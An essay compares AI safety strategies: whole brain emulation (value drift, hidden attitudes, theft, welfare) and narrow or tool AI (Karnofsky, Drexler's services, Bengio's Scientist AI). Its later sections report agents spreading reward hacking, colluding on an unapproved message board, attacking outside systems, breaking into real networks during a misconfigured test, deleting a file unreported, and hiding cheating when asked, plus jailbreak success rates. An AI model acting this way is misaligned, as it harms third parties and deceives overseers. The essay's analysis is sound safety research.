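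Other proposals need less knowledge of the brain. In 2024, Patrick Mineault and colleagues proposed several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. Developers could fine-tune models on recordings of brain activity, in the hope that they would represent the world more as people do. Developers could also imitate animal senses, which cope well with unfamiliar conditions. Finally, researchers could study artificial networks with the methods of neuroscience. The last idea is the most practical, because a researcher can record every unit in a network, switch off any of them and repeat the experiment exactly, none of which is possible in a living brain. It also requires no new brain data, so it gives AI developers no new brain algorithms.

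Researchers in the wider field of NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience and AI, have other priorities. When they met in August 2025 to review progress, they concentrated on embodiment, language, robotics, learning and brain-inspired hardware. Advances in these areas would mostly make AI more capable, so anyone funding neuroscience to improve AI safety would need to choose particular projects. For instance, a map of the hypothalamus and its neighbours would serve Byrnes's purpose while leaving out most of the cortex, the part that worries the essay's author. However, it would not show where fibres go after they leave the mapped region.

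## Whether an emulated person would be safer than other AI

Byrnes wants to identify a few human drives and build them into an AI. An older proposal is to copy a whole person, which would include the drives without anyone having to know how they work. The simplest version, which appears in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), is the hope that software would share human goals just because it was copied from a human brain.

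### The argument from inherited values

Salamon argued in the talk, which was based on joint work with Shulman, that an emulated person would be safer than other AI. An intelligent system with goals changes the world to suit them, and most changes on a very large scale would kill us. Values differ a great deal even between animal species, and software's could vary much more. Anyone designing a powerful AI would therefore have to give it values from the very small part of that range that we would survive. Someone who copies a person starts with human values. We also understand humans fairly well compared with a new kind of AI.

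The argument has four steps:

1. An accurate copy of a person has that person's values.
2. People understand one another well enough to choose somebody suitable and to predict roughly what the copy will do.
3. The copy's values survive its new life as software for long enough to matter.
4. Copies of suitable people would therefore be a safer base for building AGI than anything else available.

*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) gives three reasons for the last step. Psychology could help people choose candidates and design institutions that reward emulations for behaving well. Emulations could run fast and in large numbers, which would make it easier to monitor later, less human AI. They would also have more time to think, so they could rely more on theory and less on computing power.

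Salamon also reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon gives no numbers, and people who attend such workshops aren't a random sample, so the poll is mainly evidence of what a small community thought at the time. The result is compatible with the later workshop's advice not to accelerate emulation, because someone can think emulation would be safer and still not want superintelligence to arrive sooner. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), participants in a more recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most valuable way for neuroscience to help with AI safety, but the least feasible.

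*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk in which Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a successful emulation would remove the need to specify an AI's initial values. But the alternatives to emulation have changed since 2009, and developers no longer have to write all those values down. Language models learn a detailed picture of human values from human writing. They can usually describe what a decent person would do, but they may not do it when it matters. An emulation's main advantage would therefore be its motives, since a decent person also wants to act decently.

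### Small errors in the copy

If a copy reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour, it is hard to see how its values could differ from theirs. The difficulty is making the copy accurate enough, and modellers are most likely to make mistakes in the rules for how it learns.

Drugs give some idea of what small errors in an emulation's update rules might do. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of new memories. Neither rewires the brain from scratch, and people who take them can still hold a conversation. An emulation with such errors might resemble the original person after years on an untested drug. Its friends would recognise it, but it might learn, feel and react differently.

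An error in the rules needn't make an emulation dangerous, since millions of people take antidepressants without losing their consciences. But doctors know roughly what an antidepressant does and can change the dose, whereas a modeller would first have to discover the error. A bad enough error could also put the emulation into a state that no living brain can reach, where medical experience would be little help.

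Using machine learning to fill in missing rules could make the problem worse, because it's much easier to score an emulation on whether it finishes its work than on whether it is kind or still the same person. If a missing rule governs how people learn from seeing that they have upset someone, a substitute trained on office work might leave out that kind of learning, and the emulation would still do well at the office. It would then be partly a copied person and partly de novo AI, and the argument from inherited values would apply only to the copied part.

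The argument also assumes an original person whose character somebody can vouch for. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would have no single original. Zanichelli and colleagues also deliberately leave the question of how well current methods would preserve a personality out of their survey.

### A copy that drifts

Suppose a team copies the brain of Dana, a cautious engineer. The copy reproduces the fast signalling correctly but has a small mistake in one learning rule, so it learns slightly too much whenever it takes a risk and nothing goes wrong. It behaves just as Dana would for the first thirty seconds, because it learns almost nothing in that time, but it becomes bolder over the following weeks.

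Let one unit of boldness be the amount by which Dana's own behaviour normally varies from day to day, and let the error add b units a day. After t days the copy has drifted by

d(t) = b · t

If b is 0.1, the drift is about 0.00003 units after thirty seconds, one unit after ten days and 4.2 units after six weeks. By then the copy is bolder than anyone ever saw Dana. If the errors were the same size but random, sometimes making the copy bolder and sometimes more timid, they would partly cancel out. The typical drift would grow with the square root of time, and after six weeks it would be

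0.1 × √42 ≈ 0.65

which is within Dana's normal range. The numbers are invented, but they show that a small error in a consistent direction can matter more than a larger random one, and that a thirty-second test would detect neither.

Dana's friends could talk to the new copy for an hour without noticing anything wrong. It would remember their holidays and laugh at the right jokes, because both abilities came from the scan. The team couldn't compare the copy with Dana six weeks later, because the scan destroyed her brain. Even if she had survived, six weeks of different experiences would have made the two diverge.

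The team would therefore have to prepare before the scan. Dana could spend several months making real bets, judging moral dilemmas and learning unfamiliar skills from a fixed course of lessons, with repeat tests days and weeks later. This would show how much she normally changed and how quickly she learned and forgot. The copy would then take new versions of the same tests. The learning tasks would be especially useful because they test the update rules directly. Testing the copy over six weeks of its life would take more than eight days, even at five times human speed.

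Running a hundred copies would reveal random errors, because the copies would diverge. It wouldn't reveal the mistake that made Dana's copy bold, because all hundred would have the same faulty rule. A better check would be to build a second emulation from the same scan, using rules that another team worked out by a different method. If the two emulations diverged more under the same conditions than repeated runs of either one did, at least one set of rules would be wrong.

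Long tests on emulated mice might reveal a serious fault in learning or sleep, but they would be much less likely to reveal a fault that affected only human judgment.

Koene has proposed building up to such tests in stages. According to Foresight Institute, he would start with artificial circuits in silicon and focus on keeping errors from accumulating. Rao describes a later version with eight criteria for success and test systems whose true workings are already known. The eventual goal is a model of one particular animal that reproduces that animal's own memory. But recovering an old memory mainly tests the scan and the fast signalling, so Dana's copy could pass such a test on the day it started to go wrong.

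An emulation might also hide changes in its attitudes. After six weeks, Dana's copy would still remember how Dana used to answer questions about risk. If it had come to resent the team's precautions, it could give the old answers until the team trusted it with something important. The most convincing test would put it in a situation it believed was real and unobserved, so the team would have to lie to it.

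Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to avoid most of the drift. The operators save an emulation in a particular state, test copies of it exhaustively in staged situations, and then use fresh copies for short periods, deleting each one before its values can change much. If the team restarted Dana's copy from the saved state every day, its drift would never exceed 0.1 units. This seems a good solution for short tasks, provided the saved state is sound. It would be very awkward for a long research project, because the researcher would wake up every morning with no memory of the day before and have to rely on notes.

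### Whether a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy

Even a perfect copy would inherit a person's faults, which *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out could include aggression and a desire for power. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing someone of a suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. That would rule out some medical problems, but plenty of healthy people are cruel. The same paper more usefully suggests uploading a team of AI safety researchers together, so that no single emulation could misbehave unopposed. They would have to be different people, because copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots.

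We could know somebody very well and still not know how they would behave as software. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an emulation might be less moral than its original because its surroundings and abilities would be so different. Unlike the people we trust, an emulation might have no body or friends, might not be limited to one life, and might not live among others who can stop it. Some supporters also hope for superhuman abilities, which would take it even further from the conditions in which anyone had observed the original.

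Copying would change a person's incentives. Shulman imagines two powers armed with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. If that population consists of ordinary individuals, each faces a 90% chance of death and so has a very strong reason not to attack. If it instead consists of copies that regularly accept deletion for the good of the group, a population Shulman calls a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be almost routine, because it could make more as soon as it had the hardware. A person who would never start such a war might therefore have copies that would, even though nobody had tampered with their values.

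It is uncertain how many people would accept deletion so calmly. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or were inclined to think, that you would survive, and slightly fewer thought you would die. But emulation owners wouldn't need typical people, because they could look for the few who didn't mind being deleted and copy them.

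Competition would favour emulated people who accept being copied and deleted. Owners could save a worker at a moment of peak concentration, start a fresh copy for each short task and then delete it, which Shulman thinks might multiply productivity several times. If owners kept making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, workers who refused this treatment could be too expensive to run. At the 2023 workshop, Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people. Even if the first emulations were a few carefully chosen, conscientious people, most of the later population could be copies of others chosen for their output.

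Avramidou also used evolutionary theory to consider which emulations would multiply, but was more hopeful, because the environment determines which traits spread and people can shape the environment. This is true in principle, but the people best placed to shape it would include the companies that profit most from productive emulations.

Editing is riskier still. An owner could try different teaching methods or simulated drugs on thousands of copies, keep whichever worked best and repeat the process. Shulman expects most changes to the emulated brain to cause impairment or mental illness, and a few to make it more productive. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. After enough rounds, the first version's good character would be weak evidence about the character of the latest one.

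Resetting an emulation protects its values, but whoever controls the resets chooses which values to protect. Shulman describes armies, civil services and police forces staffed by copies of one saved state, perhaps with one copy to watch every other resident. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on terrible weapons, and copies from rival countries could inspect each other's laboratories together. They could also keep a dictatorship in power permanently, in which case the owner's character would matter more than the emulated person's.

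Perhaps the greatest danger is a single emulation that answers to nobody. At the workshop that Wiley summarised, Koene asked what would happen if the only person uploaded was a bad one, who then became something like a god. A good person in the same position would also be a concern, because nobody has observed how a human behaves when they can think faster than everyone else, copy themselves at will and never have to compromise. The weakest step in the argument from inherited values is the claim that a copy's values would survive its new life, and a better scan would not strengthen that claim.

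### Reading an emulation and reading a language model

A team that understands only a brain's parts can copy a person's intentions without being able to recognise them. It could record every spike in the emulated brain and know why each neuron fired, but still be unable to find an intention, because an intention is probably a pattern across a great many neurons. Finding that pattern takes functional understanding.

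The team could still learn a lot by experiment. It could save the state of Dana's copy, offer the copy a bribe, see what it did, then restore the saved state and try a different bribe. This would show how the copy behaved in those tests, but not what it was planning for a situation nobody had thought to test.

Researchers have much the same difficulty with language models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading and answering, with brain activity and notes that both are hard to decode. But tools can now partly decode a model's activations. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress data and then reconstruct it. Anthropic's version compresses activations into English text that describes what they contain.

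Descriptions of this kind have revealed things the models didn't say. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, the descriptions showed Claude registering that it was being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

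These are real advances, but researchers still can't reliably tell what a model is thinking. The descriptions can contain false statements, and they vary with the layer of the network researchers examine, so a suspicious description needs independent confirmation. Developers also have to avoid rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, because that could teach it to produce them whatever it was actually doing. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer about a newer Anthropic technique, opens by observing that people have already announced similar breakthroughs several times. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* uses 25 expert interviews to examine how today's oversight methods could get worse as AI improves, so researchers can't assume that future models will be as readable as current ones.

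Researchers have tools that can partly interpret language models. Similar tools might eventually work on emulations, though no emulated person exists yet. Researchers could record an emulation's brain activity while it described its thoughts, then train a neural network to match the two. But this would require an enormous number of examples, and the network would learn only from what the emulation was willing to say, so it might be least reliable when the emulation was lying.

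80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, argues in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that emulations might be easier to interpret than other AI because we have so much experience of human minds. We predict what our colleagues will do without looking inside their heads. This advantage would be greatest for a faithful copy in fairly ordinary circumstances. An emulation that had drifted from the original person, or that lived among a thousand copies of itself, would be much harder to predict this way.

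A team could try to get both kinds of understanding by studying the emulation until they knew how the brain represents intentions. That would make the emulation safer to use, but the team would also have gained much of the functional understanding that copying the brain was supposed to make unnecessary. AI developers could use that understanding too, as they could with partial brain emulations.

### Why emulation would not be a stopping point

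Salamon and Shulman did not present emulation as a permanent solution. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so Salamon expected a world with emulations either to develop AGI or to stop research permanently. The talk lists four stable outcomes: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they don't. Emulation is useful only if developing it first improves the odds of a good outcome.

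Salamon thought an emulated person would probably be safer than other AI. Governments could prepare laws and institutions for emulations, because they would know roughly what sort of minds to expect. Emulations might also take a longer view than we do, since they wouldn't have to die of old age.

Against this, 80,000 Hours points out that there would be two dangerous transitions instead of one. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives directly, e the chance that the arrival of emulations causes a catastrophe, and a′ the chance that AGI causes one later, in a world that has emulations. Going through emulation is safer only if

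1 − (1 − e)(1 − a′) < a

Suppose a is 20% and e is 5%. Emulations would then have to reduce the danger from AGI to about 16% to break even. That doesn't seem impossible, but it means emulations would have to make AGI safer as well as being safe themselves.

Brains are also hard to improve. Salamon compared them to tangled computer code, and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher at the 2019 workshop, called emulation a terrible way to develop AI that improves itself. An emulation might therefore not quickly turn into a superintelligence, which is reassuring, but the difficulty of improving it would also give people a stronger reason to move on to other kinds of AI.

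### Theft and openness

An emulation of a well-chosen person with good values could still be stolen and misused. Emulations would be files, and Shulman expects the incentive to steal them to be greater than for any existing software, because businesses spend so much more on labour than on software.

Good character would offer limited protection after a theft. The thief could ask the emulation for help with a crime, restore the saved version whenever it refused, and ask again in a different way. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of working, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is

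1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A thief could restore a stolen emulation to a saved state before each new request, so it would hear every request for the first time, while a human hostage would remember the earlier attempts and might become more suspicious. The thief could also edit or torture the emulation without the original owner ever knowing.

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, because nobody can run a large population of copies without paying for the computing power. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

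Their tentative advice in favour of openness depends on the same thing. Open research and free software would make emulation safer if its computers could be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they couldn't. A project could, however, publish its code for others to check while keeping every brain scan secure. Open research would still have the drawback of giving AI developers access to partial brain emulations.

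Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That advice is much weaker now, because if neuroscience is the last obstacle, as Sandberg's forecasting model allows, people could have enough hardware to run many emulations as soon as the first one works.

More surprisingly, they suggested that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them might be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They considered this a weaker prediction. It fits with the idea of uploading a varied team, since one person would find it harder to dominate a larger group. But nobody could interpret the emulations' minds, so safety would have to come from the emulations watching one another.

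### What people would owe an emulation

Ethical problems would begin with the animal emulations that preceded human ones, because nobody can be sure whether they would suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. A researcher who wouldn't starve a living mouse for an experiment would then need a good reason to do the equivalent to an emulated mouse.

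The case for moral concern is stronger for a human emulation. At the 2023 workshop, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare because they are similar to us. That similarity also makes them attractive for safety, which creates a conflict between safety and welfare.

Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the conflict with a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds her by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts out barely coherent, passes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and eventually thinks as clearly as an adult. The company then spends just under two calendar years, or about 10 million subjective years, making her safe. At five times human speed, this would take about a million copies running at once. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways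 the company plausibly wrongs her.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing that the process will harm her |
| Destruction | Deletes large numbers of her copies |
| Suffering | Uses fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts, and tests her with bereavement and betrayal |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped into the real world |
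| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its plans for her |
| Surveillance | Secretly monitors her behaviour and thoughts |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour without paying her |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure laboratory and sealed virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Limits abilities such as self-improvement |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, no property and no say in the rules she lives under |

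They argue that a company could easily commit each of the ten while doing ordinary safety work, and that acceptable safety work would have to avoid or justify every one. They don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. Deception is especially hard to avoid. An emulation that knew it was being tested could behave well until its release, so the company needs it to believe that the test situation is real.

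OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if it gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that companies probably wouldn't pay for this, just as most farmers don't give their cows a happy life to make up for slaughtering them. Even if companies did, benefiting someone doesn't usually cancel a wrong done to her. If you punch a colleague, you still wrong her even if you once helped her get a pay rise. Pleasure for the finished Emma also does nothing for the earlier copies that the company deleted.

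This reply seems right about deletion, although people disagree about what deletion would be. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's ethics paper, raises the question of whether stopping one version of an emulation counts as killing if other versions are still running. Someone who regards the copies as one person might see it as memory loss, but the copy being deleted might not see it that way.

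Emma is also a harder case than the one Salamon had in mind. She is a composite with no original, so the company has to shape her values from a poor starting point. A faithful copy of a decent volunteer would need much less correction, which would remove most of the reason to brainwash the copy. The volunteer could also agree to the tests in advance, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they might receive a placebo without being told.

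*Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether an emulation would be bound by a contract that only its original had signed. The copy would at least remember signing it. But patients can leave a drug trial when they like, while an emulation could leave only if the researchers let it. Suppose Dana's copy asks the team to end the tests after six weeks. Dana might have changed her mind too, so the team ought to take the request seriously. But the request might also be the first sign of drift, in which case the safe response would be to restore the version that had agreed to continue.

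## Whether limiting AI to particular tasks makes it safe

A program that scores breast X-rays does one job and stops once it has produced a score. Its developers don't have to worry that it will ask them to end a test or that its character will drift. The usual argument for keeping AI to particular tasks is that a narrow system like this has less scope for harm than a copied person or a general-purpose model. To do large-scale damage, a system needs both the ability to cause it and something that leads it to use that ability. A narrow system has few abilities and no lasting goal that would give it a reason to gather money and computing power or to stop people from switching it off.

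This seems right about the X-ray program. It is less clear how far it applies to other systems, because people use "narrow" for several different restrictions, and a system can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit on | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The information and skills the system has | Screening software that has learned only from X-rays |
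| Action | What the system can affect | A route planner that shows a route but can't steer |
| Duration | How long the system runs and what it remembers | A translation program that forgets each document |
| Aims | What the system works towards | A chess program that tries only to win the current game |

A chatbot with no access to other software contains a great deal of information but can only produce text. A thermostat runs for years but is harmless because it measures only the temperature and controls only a boiler.

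Limits on action and duration make a system much easier to test. If a system chooses among m possible outputs at each step and runs for T steps, it can produce m^T different sequences. Software that gives one score from 1 to 10 can produce ten. An AI agent that chooses among 50 commands and runs for 100 steps can produce

50^100 ≈ 10^170

Most of these sequences would achieve nothing, good or bad, but nobody can check them all, so testers have to rely on samples.

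Limits on knowledge can make a system worse at its job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers can restrict a system's task without restricting what it knows about the world. For example, a translation system can translate better if it knows more about the world. A developer who wants an excellent translator may therefore build one that knows far more than vocabulary and grammar, and would then have to rely on the other three limits for safety.

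Limits on an AI system's aims are the hardest to verify. A developer can read a list of the system's permissions and switch it off after an hour, but has to infer its aims from its behaviour, because training only rewards certain results.

### Advice without action

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed limiting AI's actions. He was criticising a research institute that wanted to give powerful AI safe goals, and thought it had neglected the possibility of AI with no goals at all. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that would be served by tricking a driver into taking that route. The forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes the argument at length.

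Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after the same calculation:

A* = the action A that gives the highest P(A, D)

Tools and agents both use the data they have to score possible actions and find the one that scores highest. A tool displays that action and explains its likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they could build AGI and leave the execution out. If such a system needed more data, it would recommend collecting some. People could then examine its reasoning without fear that it was deliberately misleading them.

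The main difficulty is that people will pay more for agents. Most drivers would prefer a car that takes them to their destination to excellent directions, as the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out. Waiting for human approval also slows everything down. If approval takes up a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the work by a factor of at most

1/h

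If the person's part takes half of the original working time (h = 50%), speeding up the AI's part can never make the work go more than twice as fast. As the AI's part gets faster, the person's part takes up a larger share of the total time, so the incentive to remove the person grows.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This is a good argument about ability, but it leaves out the cost of accidents. A hospital that has to pay for an agent's mistakes might reasonably prefer a tool.

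Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, because almost all software did. This now looks wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes autonomous agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. Karnofsky had considered that people might race to build agents, and replied that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore theories of safe goals. That may be true of the most reckless developers, but ordinary commercial demand was enough to make agents widespread.

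Even when a person must approve each action, that protection can weaken over time. People check less carefully as they come to trust a tool, and its summary of a plan might leave out the one drawback they would have cared about. Eventually they may approve everything, and the tool would then effectively be acting on its own, only with a delay.

### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services, starts from how companies develop AI. In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) says that research and development consists of tasks, and that AI can automate tasks. Automating enough of them would let AI technology improve AI technology. The resulting collection of services could do nearly anything, including develop new services. If a court needed a translator for a rare language, the development services would build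 one.

On this view, the collection of systems as a whole has general intelligence, and no single system needs it. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler presents this mostly as a description of where AI is heading and partly as advice.

The safety benefits come from the divisions between services. Developers could restrict the information and resources each service receives, even if nobody understood how it worked. Services could also compete and check one another's results. Drexler says this would reduce the problem of controlling AGI but not solve it, and he calls for further study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging.

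Task-specific services might together pursue an open-ended goal, even if none does so alone. Suppose a shop connects four services: one writes advertisements, another chooses who sees them, another measures sales, and the last suggests changes. A scheduler repeats the cycle every hour. The developers have limited each service to a small job that ends, but they haven't limited the loop, which keeps adjusting the advertisements to raise sales. If misleading advertisements sell more, the loop will probably come to favor them.

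Working together can also make individual agents behave worse. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their attempts at automatically checked tasks. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had previously seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

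The finding hardest to square with Drexler's hope that services would check one another is that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. The other agents could still see the rejected idea.

Drexler also argues that developers can easily disrupt collusion between AI systems. OpenAI's agents provided a counterexample in July 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

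The agents in both cases ran on general-purpose models, so they could understand one another's messages and see how to use them. Dividing work among many agents is therefore not enough to make it safe. Services with narrow knowledge might be much safer, because a translation program and a program that scores X-rays, for example, have no common language in which to collude. Drexler's proposal doesn't require narrow knowledge, so collusion is a greater risk than the word "services" suggests.

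### An AI that only explains and predicts

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose limiting an AI's aims. Their "Scientist AI" would have very broad knowledge, but it would use it to explain observations and estimate how likely various answers are, not to pursue goals. They suggest using it to speed up science, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

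Keeping an AI from having goals takes some care, because even a system that only makes predictions can be rewarded for changing the world. Suppose depositors ask whether their bank will fail. If the system predicts that it will and they believe the prediction, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training that rewards accurate predictions would then reward the system for causing bank runs.

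Bengio and colleagues suggest two precautions. One is to fix the training objective so that it doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. The other is to restrict it to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under conditions that may not hold. For the bank, developers could ask for

P(the bank fails | nobody reads the answer)

The answer can't affect its own accuracy, because the question assumes that nobody reads it.

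These precautions don't stop someone else from building an agent around the system. A short program could query the system for the action most likely to raise a company's profits, carry it out, and repeat. The combined system would have a goal even though the Scientist AI itself still had none. Prediction can also come close to agency without any such program. The essay on tool AI notes that GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, was surprisingly good at imitating agents.

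Using a Scientist AI to check other systems seems the most promising of its three uses, because it takes into account that people will build agents. The checker would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. The checker would need broad knowledge to do this narrow task well. It would also have to be very reliable, because an agent might propose thousands of actions, and underestimating the danger of just one could let it cause harm.

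### Narrow jobs for general-purpose models

In practice, a company can give a general-purpose model a narrow assignment, which is much simpler than any of these proposals. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that show how this can fail. Each happened in a cybersecurity test in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In all four cases, Claude broke into real systems belonging to other organisations.

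The models had a narrow aim, but a narrow aim can leave out other people's interests. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. It attributed their behavior to recklessness, meaning that they kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm, and to a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

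The other three limits were missing. The models knew a great deal about computer security, the faulty setup let them act on the real internet, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

The models' belief in what they had been told only partly explains their behaviour. One model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same incident, it usually continued. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, kept going when researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence against it. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Such incidents seem to be rare, since a search of about 481 million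 records found no others as serious.

Less dramatic failures are common. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test covers 25 scenarios and counts an agent as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or crosses a boundary it should respect. Faisal describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

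| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The large ones show that developers can reduce cheating a great deal without narrowing a model's abilities. But even the best rate matters for an agent that works all day. If a model cheats on 0.8% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 of them is

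1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with different warnings against cheating. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five leading models it tested on such tasks, and that most didn't admit it when asked. The institute counted only actions that broke the rules or went outside the task, and it hadn't prompted any model to cheat.

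All of this is much stronger evidence against the safety of narrow assignments than against the safety of narrow systems. A model given a narrow assignment keeps its other abilities and can use them if they help finish the job. Connecting a chess program to the internet by mistake would have no effect, because the program can only produce chess moves, and a flaw would make it lose games. The 2026 cases therefore show that the original argument about narrow systems doesn't apply to most of what companies now sell as AI for a particular job, but they don't refute the argument itself.

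### A tool that can't tell who is using it

A truly narrow system can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. Researchers looking for new medicines use programs that design proteins to attach to a chosen target in the body. Such a program contains information about protein shapes and very little else, can only print a design, stops after a few minutes, and optimizes only for a good fit. It satisfies all four limits, yet someone could choose a target in order to hurt people.

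Limiting a program to one task does not limit the purposes people use it for. Drexler lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of AI services, and the essay on tool AI acknowledges that people could misuse even a safe tool. A protein design is still a long way from a weapon, because an attacker would also need the skill and equipment to make the protein and get it to work outside a computer.

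Narrow knowledge removes one form of protection. A general-purpose model can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. Gray Swan tests how well these refusals withstand attempts to get help with biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, and Faisal reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. The protein program can't refuse at all, because its input is the shape of a target, which looks the same whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a poisoner.

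Protection therefore has to come from outside the program. Its owners can check who is using it, and companies that make genetic material to order can check what their customers are buying. Checking users works only while the owners control the program, because anyone with their own copy can run it in private. A general-purpose agent could also operate the program for somebody who didn't know how, and the two together would not be limited to one task even though the program still is.

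### Narrowing a copied person

Narrow systems are clearly easier to test than emulations. The developers of screening software can specify what a correct answer is, and the Swedish trial could count the cancers that the software and radiologists missed. Nobody could write a specification for Dana, the engineer whose brain a team copied in the earlier example. Her copy would bring her ambition, loyalties, fears and sense of humour to every job, even those that needed none of them. The team could test how well it checked engineering drawings, but that would reveal little about what it might do if it felt cheated.

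The team could impose two of the four limits from outside, by keeping the copy on an isolated computer where it could act only by answering questions, and by restarting it from a saved state every day. The team couldn't do much about the copy's knowledge or aims, because removing Dana's knowledge of computer security, or her resentment of a former boss, would take functional understanding.

For similar reasons, Karnofsky acknowledged that copying and enhancing a human mind as a "black box" might rule out a tool mode. Programmers can leave the execution step out of software they wrote, but nobody knows how to separate a brain's calculations from its wishes. Even if Dana's copy could only give advice, it would have its own reasons for giving it. That would make it a confined agent, which is what Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

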